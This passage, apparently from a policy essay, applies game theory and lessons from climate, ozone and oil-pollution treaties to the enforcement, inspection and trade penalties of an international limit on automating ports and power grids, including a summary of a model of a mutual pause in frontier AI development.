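These results assume that a state either keeps its crews or doesn't, or that each further unit of restraint costs the same. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) shows that full cooperation can also survive when countries can choose any level of emissions, as long as the discount factor is high enough.

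Limited punishment can still fail, because the test covers only whether the punishers themselves would rather forgive. During the punishment, the six innocent states and the cheater each lose 3 units compared with full cooperation, while each punisher gains only half a unit. The seven could pay each punisher 1 unit to stop and still be far better off. If governments can make such deals, the threat is again not credible.

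The punishers' gain also gives them a reason to make false accusations, so an independent body would have to decide who had cheated, and a rota agreed in advance could settle who punishes. The margin is also thin, because a state that cheated and never came back would get 6 units in every period after the first, only half a unit less than if it complied. If its crews cost 4.1 units rather than 3.5, it would prefer to stay out for good.

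Lower costs would make the threat easier to sustain. If states had a discount factor of 0.7, the treaty would fail at a cost of 3.5 but only just hold at a cost of 3. Kratzsch, Sieg and Stegemann (2011), in *A Full Participation Agreement on Global Emission Reduction through Strategic Investments*, show that a single country might find it worthwhile to pay for research that cuts costs enough to make a treaty possible. It would have to share the results for free, and each country would prefer that another paid. For automation, the equivalent might be cheap manual controls or simulators that maintain a small crew's skills.

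People may not behave as these models predict. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Helland and Hovi, 2004) tested Barrett's version, in which everyone punishes, in an experiment with 40 students in Oslo. In each round, a student could either keep a sum of money (6, 12 or 21 units) or give it up so that every member of the group received 3 units. The theory predicts more contributors when contributing costs more, with three at a cost of 6, five at 12 and seven at 21. Instead, contributions fell as the cost rose. In groups of ten, students contributed in half of their decisions at the lowest cost, a third at the middle cost and 23 percent at the highest.

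Helland and Hovi then explained the strategy to the students and chose who should contribute, but contributions still fell as the cost rose. The experiment didn't test punishment by only a few players, but it suggests that the theory is more useful for identifying empty threats than for predicting how many states will cooperate.

### When the punishment is to automate

A country that punishes a defector by automating its own ports may find it hard to bring the dockers back, whereas one that punishes a polluter by polluting can usually stop a few years later. In the ten-state example, a punisher gains only half a unit by automating for one period. At a discount factor of 0.83, this gain disappears and the punisher would rather forgive if rehiring and retraining its crews will cost more than 0.6 units, about a sixth of what the crews cost for a single period.

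If the crews could never come back, the threat would be credible because the three punishers would gain by carrying it out, getting 7 units in every period instead of 6.5. But a single violation would then take the three out of the treaty permanently, and even if the other seven kept their crews, the ten states' total gain would fall from 65 to 45.5 units per period.

Operators can restore service by hand if they still have the workers and equipment to do it. After hackers cut the power in parts of western Ukraine in December 2015, utility workers restored it within hours by going to substations and closing the circuit breakers. That case is weak evidence that a port could do the same if it dismissed its crane drivers ten years ago and replaced its cranes with ones that have no cab. The yearly drill in the example limit would help preserve the ability to work by hand, but a state that automates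 as a punishment stops holding drills.

Punishers could automate the work but keep their crews on paid standby, which would let them reverse the punishment in a day. But this would hardly hurt the cheater. The risk of a takeover would barely rise if the crews could still shut the port down, and the punishers would still be paying most of the wages. Retaliation in kind hurts the cheater mainly by making the world more dangerous, so reducing that danger also weakens the punishment.

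The threat to automate in response also works only for some patterns of danger. Under the weakest-link rule, the first automated country creates all the danger, so if others then automate, the cheater loses only some of the business it has taken from them. Under the best-shot rule, the danger arises when the last country automates, so retaliation would be equally terrible for the cheater and the punisher.

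In the two-state game, a state's threat to automate in response is credible only if it fails the follow test, meaning that it would rather automate than be the only one to hold back. In the earlier assurance game, a state gets −8 by following a rival that has automated and −9 by holding back, so its threat is credible. In the game of chicken, it gets −7 by following and −5 by holding back, so its threat is a bluff. Greater fear of a takeover makes a government's threat less credible.

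### A test for restarting an AI race

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan considers the same question for an agreement to pause frontier AI development between two rival powers, one of which is six months behind the other. If inspectors find that one country has secretly resumed, the other can wait or restart its own programme, and Gan examines when it would actually restart.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of catastrophe if one or both countries advance. Z is the value of strategic control over the outcome, and χ is the share of that control a country would have in an open race. Y is what survival is worth apart from control, and k is the extra cost of racing rather than pausing. Restarting is credible when

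(1 − p₂)χZ > k + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the control a country regains by restarting, multiplied by the chance that it survives to use it. The right side is the cost of racing plus the extra risk to everything else it values. In Gan's main example, p₁ is 20 percent, p₂ is 40 percent, Z is 4, χ is one half, Y is 1 and k is 0.6. The left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the country restarts. If p₂ were above 53 percent and nothing else changed, the country would rather wait, so its threat would not be credible.

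When Gan uses the risks from a published scenario of rapid AI progress, in which racing from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader's threat to race if its rival cheats is not credible at first. The leader would rather tolerate the cheating than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the paper's baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can then last until month 10.4. In a milder version, where racing carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible at once. But because a race is less dangerous, cooperation is worth so little that the countries will pay for enough monitoring only at the very beginning.

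The numbers are illustrative, as Gan says, and the value of control is a guess. For ports and power grids, Z would be far smaller. Automating them also saves money, so k would be negative, and the test becomes the follow test from the two-state game. A government would retaliate to recover wages and trade, but only if it thought its own automation added little danger.

### What inspectors could see

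Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheater. In Gan's main example, complying is worth 2.5, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and being caught leads to a race worth 1.0. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to make complying the better choice. However, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which might worry its rival more than the model reflects.

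Some parts of an automation limit would be easy to inspect. Driverless trucks and cranes are visible from outside the fence, and payrolls and shift records would show how many people held the posts. Token staff would be harder to detect. A port could meet the limit with hundreds of employees who have never run a crane by hand, or with an emergency switch that no longer cuts the power. Inspectors would have to watch the crew stop the site and then run it with the AI systems off. They would also have to arrive unannounced, because a port that knew the date could borrow a competent crew.

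Suppose a country has 200 grid and port sites and inspectors hold surprise drills at 20 of them each year. If the country cheats at ten sites, the inspectors have a 66 percent chance of visiting at least one within a year. Combined with a threat to end the treaty permanently, that chance would deter any government with a yearly discount factor above 0.60, which almost all governments have.

The punishment by three states is the one that punishers would actually carry out, but it is milder, so it needs much better inspections. A cheater gains 2.5 units and loses 3 units in the next period if caught. To deter cheating at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the chance of being caught has to be at least 88 percent, which would take 37 drills a year instead of 20.

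Gan cites a US government assessment of START, the treaty that limited American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons. The assessment treated collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate parts of verification. Under an automation limit, most of the arguments could be about whether a violation matters. A port that keeps 48 percent of its old posts has broken the rule, but its crew may still be able to shut the port down, while the crew of a port at 55 percent may not. A treaty that treated the first case as grounds for retaliation and ignored the second would punish the wrong state.

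Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but leaves out the harm to a country's security when inspections reveal its secrets to a rival. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that this harm is why arms control is rare. It could be large for a power grid, where inspectors would learn how to shut the system down.

### Machines held in reserve

A state can obey a limit on automation while preparing to break it. It could fill warehouses with robots, write and test the control software, and install remote links that it leaves switched off. Its ports would have as many dockers as before, but it could replace them much faster.

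Gan finds a similar problem in an AI pause. Both countries' AI capabilities stay frozen, but their computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme would progress faster the later it began. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. This gives the other side less time to find out and respond, and adequate monitoring becomes more expensive. In Gan's main example, the countries stop being willing to pay for it after 18.9 months, although the visible gap between them hasn't changed. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, while a two-month delay in restarting cuts it to 10.9.

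The earlier prisoners' dilemma gives a rough equivalent for infrastructure. A state there gets 0 if both restrain themselves, 2 if it automates alone and −3 if the other responds by automating too. A 40 percent chance of being caught before the change is complete is enough to deter it. The inspections this requires depend on how long the change takes:

| Time needed to automate fully | Longest average wait for inspectors to find out |
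|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 months | 6 months |

Quite lax inspections are enough if a state has to build and install the machines after it decides to cheat, but inspectors must be twenty times as quick if the machines are already in a warehouse.

The treaty could therefore limit the machines as well as their use. Harstad argues that a self-enforcing climate treaty may have to restrict investment in "brown technology", such as drilling equipment, even if the treaty already limits emissions, because this technology makes it more tempting to pollute later. But robots and control software have many other uses. A warehouse robot might later work on a quay, so a strict limit would affect much of the economy. A narrower rule could cover equipment that only a port or power station needs, and require each site to keep its manual controls.

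Harstad also argues that, in some cases, the best climate treaty makes countries invest less in green technology than they would like, because a country with plenty of clean energy would have little reason to punish a cheat by burning more fuel. Similarly, states that had no spare machines and had spent heavily on training crews could not quickly retaliate by automating. Keeping some spare machines makes the threat to retaliate more credible, but any state that has them can also use them to cheat. If the treaty relied on another kind of punishment, it could ban spare machines without weakening enforcement.

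### Leaving instead of cheating

A state that can't or won't comply with a treaty may not need to hide it. Harstad writes that Canada found its promised emission cuts costly during the first commitment period of the Kyoto Protocol and withdrew in 2011. A punishment that applies only to members who break the rules doesn't affect a government that gives notice and leaves.

Even a country that stayed in and cheated from the first year could have expected at least seven years before any penalty. Fujita and Takashima note that the first commitment period lasted five years and that, under the rules for reporting emissions, nobody would detect a violation until two or three years after the period ended. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that delay is about twice the longest at which the limited punishment in the ten-state example still works.

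Barrett warned in 1998 that the Kyoto Protocol contained nothing to deter free riders, unlike the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it. Canada's later withdrawal from Kyoto suggests that an automation treaty should tie its punishments to what a state does with its ports and power stations, whether or not the state is still a member. This is only one case, and it doesn't prove that Canada left for lack of a deterrent. A long notice period for withdrawal would also help, if inspections continued until it ended.

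### Threats of sabotage

Rivals could also threaten to disable a cheater's automated systems instead of automating their own. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes this threat against AI projects that aim to dominate other states. Disabling automated infrastructure would have one clear advantage over retaliating in kind, because if it worked, it would remove some of the danger instead of adding to it.

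In the earlier assurance game, a state whose rival has automated gets −9 by doing nothing and −8 by automating too. Sabotage that forced the rival back to human crews would return both states to 0, minus their losses from the conflict. The state would therefore prefer sabotage to automating if it expected to lose less than 8 units in the conflict. This makes the threat credible against a weak state that can't hit back. The threat is less credible between nuclear powers, because both would know that they could easily lose more than 8 units.

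Sabotage might also fail to bring the crews back. A port that had dismissed its dockers would stop operating, and an attack on a power grid would cut off hospitals and homes. The cheater might respond by attacking the other side's ports or by guarding its automated systems more closely, which would make them harder for anyone, including its own citizens, to shut down. Gan notes, citing Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. A threat that works against today's control systems may not work against those in use ten years from now, and the treaty would have to last much longer than that.

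## Trade penalties and minimum participation rules

Closing markets to a defector would hurt it without making an AI takeover more likely, and would risk war less than sabotage would. Economists call it issue linkage when governments make cooperation on one subject depend on cooperation on another. If a treaty linked trade to a limit on automation, members would trade freely only with states that kept people working in their ports and power grids.

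Trade is between two countries at a time, so a country can punish the partner that wronged it and spare the rest. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recalls the tariffs that the United States put on imported steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and its rules then allowed the European Union to retaliate with tariffs. The EU chose politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start.

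The Kyoto Protocol's penalty was much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could offset the penalty by demanding a looser one. A treaty that punished a port for automating too much by making it hire extra dockers later would have the same flaw.

### How a trade link changes the game

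*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) models a treaty whose members supply a public good, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on non-members. Here, the public good can be restraint in automation. Whether a state joins then depends on the lead and follow tests from the two-state game, with trade added.

If all the other states have joined, joining costs a state the gain from free riding but frees it from everybody's tariffs. If no other state has joined, joining costs the same gain but lets the state put tariffs on everyone. Such tariffs can pay if nobody retaliates, because foreign sellers may cut their prices to keep their customers. There are four possible games:

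| | Would join alone | Would not join alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Would join if all others had** | Joining always pays | Assurance game |
| **Would not join if all others had** | Chicken | Prisoners' dilemma |

The left-hand column assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. If they do, a lone member is in a trade war with every other country and still loses the benefits of the automation it gives up, so no state joins alone. With retaliation, the game is a prisoners' dilemma if free riding is worth more than free trade with all the other states, and an assurance game if it is worth less. Barrett and Dannenberg think outsiders would retaliate even if they had promised not to, because once members had imposed tariffs, the outsiders' best response would be to impose their own.

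### The tipping point

In the ten-state example that introduced free riding, keeping the limit costs a state 3 units and gives every state 1, so a free rider gains 2. Now suppose that free trade with one partner is worth half a unit more than a trade war with it. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a state gains by joining if the number of other members is above

(N − 1)/2 + F/(2T),

where N is the number of states, F is the gain from free riding and T is the value of free trade with one partner. Here the result is 6.5. Once seven states have joined, the remaining three all do better by joining too.

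If all ten states join, each gets 11.5 units, 7 from the limit and 4.5 from trade. If none join, each gets 4.5, but a state that joins alone gets −2. If only five join, each member gets 4, which is less than with no treaty, while each outsider gets 7.

The more valuable trade is, the fewer members it takes to reach the tipping point. If T is 1, six members are enough to draw in the rest. If T is 0.25, a state joins only after all nine others have, and below about 0.22 the game is a prisoners' dilemma. However valuable trade is, a state gains by joining only if more than half of the others have joined. A government that gives each of the others an even chance of joining should therefore stay out. In the main example, it should join only if it puts that chance at 72 percent or more.

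### Groups that could choose to link

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the theory on 400 students at two German universities, in 80 groups of five. In each round, a student handed in either a red card, which supplied the public good, or a black card, which didn't. The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. In the unlinked game, students kept the full gains from trade whichever card they chose, and a black card always earned more than a red one. In the linked game, any two students who handed in different colors both lost their gains from trade with each other.

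Half the groups played a version with high gains from trade, and half played one with low gains. If everyone handed in black, each player earned 17 tokens in the high version and 9 in the low one. If everyone handed in red, each player earned 22 tokens in the high version and 14 in the low one. A player who handed in the only red card in the linked game earned 2 tokens. Each token was worth 4 cents.

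The groups played five rounds of the unlinked game. They then voted four times, each time choosing which game to play for the next five rounds. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote imposed the linked game on the whole group, and every player could still hand in either card. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed three of five votes when gains were high and four when they were low, which matched the tipping points. Players who had voted for the link then had to hand in red cards. Each combination of rule and gains had 20 groups.

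With high gains, 19 of the 20 groups under each rule tried linking at least once. Fifteen of the unilateral groups coordinated very successfully and four failed, while almost all the multilateral groups did well. With low gains, all 20 unilateral groups tried linking, but fewer than half succeeded. Only 15 multilateral groups tried it, and they succeeded.

| Rule and gains from trade | Groups linking after the first vote | Groups linking after the last vote | Red cards in linked groups after the last vote |
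|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Multilateral, high | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Unilateral, low | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Multilateral, low | 40% | 75% | 100% |

The unilateral groups with low gains from trade all linked at the first opportunity and earned an average of 10.8 tokens per round, less than the 11.3 they had earned before linking. In 15 of 18 cases, unilateral groups that had failed to coordinate either kept failing or gave up on the link. The multilateral rule produced higher earnings when the gains from trade were low and made no significant difference when they were high. It protected the worst-performing groups whether the gains were low or high.

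The commitment seems to have mattered more than the vote. In another 40 groups, a majority had to approve the link, but players who had voted for it could still hand in black. These groups did no better than the unilateral ones. This weakens the case for a treaty between sovereign states, because the experimenters could force players to keep their word. Barrett and Dannenberg note that international law obliges states to keep treaties they have ratified, but a government can ignore that obligation more easily than the students could override the experiment's software.

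The experiment also guaranteed free trade to groups that didn't link. Real trade relations can break down for other reasons, and a threat to withdraw free trade has little effect on a state that expects to lose it anyway. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) still conclude in the published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, that unilateral linking is at best an assurance game with an unreliable outcome.

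### Signing without going first

Under a minimum participation rule, a treaty binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. Suppose the minimum in the ten-state example is seven. The first state to ratify can go on automating and trading as before until six others have ratified, so no state risks limiting automation alone and ending up with −2. Once seven have ratified, the treaty takes effect and the other three have reason to join.

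The lowest minimum that works is seven members, but it is fragile because each member would have only six partners and would rather leave unless the remaining states join quickly. With a minimum of eight, no member would want to leave even if the last two states stayed out. But a higher minimum gives reluctant governments more power to hold up the treaty, and a minimum of ten would let any single state block it.

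Without the trade penalty, even a minimum of ten signatories might not get every state to join. If one state refused to sign, the other nine would still gain 6 units each by going ahead, so the holdout could expect them to waive the rule. With the penalty, the nine don't need to threaten to abandon the treaty, because a lone outsider gets 9 units and would get 11.5 by joining. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009) examines why states that are tempted to free-ride agree to bind themselves with a minimum participation rule. In its model, a minimum can sustain a coalition, but only among some of the states.

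The Kyoto Protocol also had a minimum participation rule, and Barrett judges that it did little to change behaviour. Delay is another problem. Only 40 percent of the multilateral groups with low gains linked after their first vote. If governments were as slow, ports would keep replacing their crews with machines while countries were still signing the treaty.

### The ban that nobody had to impose

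The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined a minimum participation rule with a trade penalty. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries had ratified it, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It also banned trade between members and outsiders in ozone-depleting substances and products containing them. According to Inside Climate News, the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until the rest had almost no choice but to join too.

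Barrett reports that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Countries believed the threat because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without a ban, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage. Similarly, members of an automation treaty would have the strongest reason to penalise outsiders where rivalry is greatest, as between competing ports. They would have little reason to penalise a country for automating its waterworks.

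Barrett modelled the ban in a 2016 article, which Ruhr University Bochum's lecture slides *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) summarise. Under the ban, members and outsiders lose the gains from trading with each other, but production no longer shifts abroad. The payoffs give the same tipping point formula as above.

Negotiators in Montreal also planned to ban goods made using the chemicals, even if the finished goods contained none. Experts found this unworkable, and members never adopted it. An automation treaty would face a similar difficulty with electricity, since nobody can tell from a steel beam whether people ran the grid that powered the mill. Port use is easier to trace, because shipping documents normally record where a container was loaded. An exporter could still truck the container to a port in a neighbouring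 country that kept the limit, but the detour would cost money and take business from the automated port.

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* attributes much of Montreal's success to favourable conditions. The risk of skin cancer was easy to explain, scientists agreed on the cause, reasonable substitutes existed, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Barrett also calls the starting conditions unusually favourable. The companies that made the harmful chemicals were well placed to sell the replacements, and by July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to cover poorer countries' costs of complying.

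An automation limit would have few of these advantages. Governments don't agree on the danger, and keeping crews costs more every year that machines improve. Manufacturers might resist a limit less than dockside employers would, though, because a company that makes driverless cranes can usually also make cranes with cabs.

### Tankers that needed somewhere to dock

Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for ballast and pump the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. An average tanker lost about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, according to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995). Governments first met to discuss the problem in 1926, but agreements limiting discharges achieved little for half a century, as Barrett recounts.

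The MARPOL treaty, which took effect in 1983, kept limits on discharges but also required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks and a system that washed the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the oil could save $17,000 per voyage. Most shipping states therefore opposed the equipment rules. Mitchell writes that they agreed largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

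Yet Mitchell (1994) found in *Regime design matters* that owners complied with the expensive equipment rules much more than captains complied with the discharge limits. Both sets of rules gave people strong economic reasons to cheat and applied to the same countries over the same period, so the difference probably came from the design of the rules. Governments needed aircraft and naval patrols to enforce a limit of 60 litres of oil per mile, whereas an inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had separate ballast tanks, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked them.

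The equipment rules also spread because coastal states controlled access to their ports. A tanker is worth less to its owner if it can't enter important harbours. As more coastal states turned away ships without the equipment, more owners and countries had reason to adopt the standard.

The example limit requires people to hold half the posts. This is more like a discharge limit than an equipment rule, because someone has to count the posts and check who is working. A rule that every crane must have a cab, or every substation a hand-operated switch, would be easier to inspect. But a crane cab is useful only with a trained driver, whereas separate ballast tanks keep oil out of the sea whoever is on board. An automation treaty could therefore use equipment rules to make inspections easier, but it would still need drills.

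### Coordination instead of enforcement

Barrett argued in a 2016 article that negotiators should look for agreements that need only coordination, because states coordinate better than they enforce. The article's main examples of success include smallpox eradication and the Montreal Protocol. In Ruhr University Bochum's version of the smallpox case, a country loses by eliminating the disease while others still have it, because infected travellers could bring it back. Once every other country has eliminated smallpox, the last one gains by doing the same, because everyone can then stop vaccinating. Eradication is therefore an assurance game without any trade penalty, whereas Montreal's negotiators had to create such a game by adding the trade ban.

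In his slides on the Paris Agreement, Barrett proposes negotiating coordination treaties alongside the agreement and names ocean shipping, aluminium, electric cars and electricity transmission as candidates. He regards new technical standards for aircraft and the extension of the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons as a start.

A penalty severe enough to turn a prisoners' dilemma into an assurance game may be hard to believe. Barrett himself warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, and that using trade restrictions to enforce an agreement that others think unfair may provoke a trade war. Governments may also weaken a treaty's obligations so that nobody incurs the penalties. States that agree on the need for a common standard may still disagree about its content. For example, a country that exports driverless cranes would want a looser equipment rule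 than one that employs many dockers.

Barrett responds by dividing the problem and using whatever enforcement suits each part, because a treaty that bundles everything is only as enforceable as its weakest part. He recommends trade restrictions for industries that compete internationally, with money to help poorer countries comply, but not for electricity, which countries rarely trade. For power grids, he would rely on governments to enforce their own rules and compare their efforts. He acknowledges that this wouldn't achieve the ideal outcome. Under his approach, a limit on automation might be split into one treaty for ports, backed by trade penalties, and a separate, weaker one for grids.

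### Climate clubs and the EU's border charge

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known case for trade penalties in a 2015 address to the American Economic Association. In his model of a "climate club", members adopt a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Nordhaus found that without penalties, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, but small tariffs could hold together a large coalition that cut them substantially. The number of countries that joined ranged from none to all, depending on the carbon price and the tariff.

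Barrett and Dannenberg criticize Nordhaus for assuming that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate, which excludes the trade war that Barrett and Dannenberg consider likely. They also object that he finds the outcome with a computer algorithm. A result in which every country joins could therefore come from a game in which each country is always better off joining, or from an assurance game, in which governments could easily end up with no club at all.

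The European Union's carbon border charge has a narrower purpose than Nordhaus's tariff. It makes importers of goods such as steel, cement and aluminium pay roughly what EU producers pay for their emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. This protects European producers but doesn't punish a country for its climate policy as a whole. The charge applies to goods imported since January 2026, but importers can't start buying the certificates to pay for it until February 2027, so it is too early to tell how much the charge changes other countries' policies.

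Early reactions showed that countries won't simply accept such charges. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and that August the EU promised the United States that it would work on applying the charge more flexibly. Turkey, by contrast, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a national emissions trading system, partly so that its exporters could pay at home rather than at the EU's border.

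A border charge for automated ports could likewise cancel their cost advantage. In the earlier estimate, the limit added 10 percent to handling costs of $100 per TEU, so the charge would be $10 per TEU. That would remove much of the rivalry between ports, but a state could still free-ride on the safety others provided, so the agreement would still attract only a small coalition.

### Who could refuse access to whom

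To deter free riding, the penalty would have to exceed everything a state gains by breaking the limit. For a port complex handling 20 million TEU a year, that gain is at most about $410 million a year, or $20.50 per TEU. If half the port's cargo travelled to or from members, the members would have to charge about $41 per TEU on that cargo. This is small compared with the cost of shipping a container across an ocean, which often exceeds $1,000.

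Members could go further and turn away ships that had recently called at an automated port. Under a similar US rule, ships that have traded in Cuba generally cannot load or unload in US ports for 180 days. Such a ban would severely damage a transshipment hub, but would harm members relatively little if another hub had room. The Kühne Center (2023) describes ports and shipping routes as a network whose benefits should rise with the number of participants, so a hub that lost some routes would also become less useful for its remaining ones.

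A ban on ships from a major economy would be far more expensive. If Europe and the United States turned away ships that had called at automated Chinese ports, they would lose many of their own imports or pay for separate fleets and detours. Both they and China would find the threat of a modest surcharge more credible. In the earlier estimate, a large country gained $41 billion a year by breaking the limit, or about 0.14 percent of its $30 trillion output. A trade penalty wouldn't have to be very severe to cost it more than that, but retaliation would cost the members too.

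Recent disputes over shipping make retaliation seem likely. Riviera's *From trade threats to climate costs* describes American moves to impose punitive port fees on Chinese-built tankers. The United States began charging fees on Chinese ships in October 2025, and China began charging American ships on the same day. In November, both governments suspended the fees for a year. Also in October 2025, the United States threatened port fees and visa restrictions against countries that supported a charge on ships' emissions, and members of the International Maritime Organization postponed their vote on the charge by a year. A powerful country outside a treaty can thus use access to its ports to block the treaty as well as to support it.

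Members could also refuse to sell equipment, for example by banning exports of cranes without cabs or manual controls. Customs officers could check compliance by inspecting the cranes, much as they could with Montreal's ban on products containing the chemicals. China would have to take part, since Chinese manufacturers supply most of the world's large quay cranes. The US Coast Guard said in 2024 that Chinese-made cranes accounted for nearly 80 percent of those at US ports. If China stayed out, it could sell automated cranes to other non-members and withhold spare parts from members. Software would be harder to control, because a port can copy it or write its own.

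For power grids, the equivalent would be a ban on selling transformers or control systems to countries that broke the limit. Governments might hesitate to impose one because it could leave hospitals and homes in those countries without electricity. Neighbours on a shared grid could threaten to cut the connection, but both sides would lose backup power in an emergency. Disconnecting can also take years, so the threat would do little to deter a government that wanted to automate now. The Baltic states disconnected from the Russian grid in February 2025 after years of preparing a link to the rest of Europe.

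### Whether compatibility favours people or machines

Trade penalties would be less necessary if using human crews made a port more compatible with others. Barrett describes a clean technology that is very expensive for one country to adopt alone but becomes cheaper as others adopt it, until even a free rider would rather switch. He suggests hydrogen-powered ships might spread this way, because a ship needs fuel at both ends of its route.

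A port is equally compatible with its neighbours whether they keep their crane drivers or dismiss them, because containers have standard sizes and fittings. A crewed crane in one port can load a ship that an automated crane unloads in another.

As automation spreads to ships, compatibility could start to favour automated ports. A ship without a crew would need port equipment that can moor it and secure its cargo without people. Each port that installed this equipment would make such ships more useful, and each new crewless ship would give other ports a reason to install it. Past some point, a port that relied on human workers might lose traffic because it couldn't serve the newest ships.

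Members could try to prevent this by borrowing the approach used for tankers. Their ports could admit only ships that people can moor, load and unload by hand. If the members controlled enough important harbours, shipowners would probably build all their ships that way, because a ship that met the standard could go anywhere. Automated ports could still handle these ships, so the rule wouldn't protect jobs, but ports that kept their dockers could still serve the whole fleet. The standard would be much cheaper to adopt before shipowners had ordered thousands of ships that didn't meet it.
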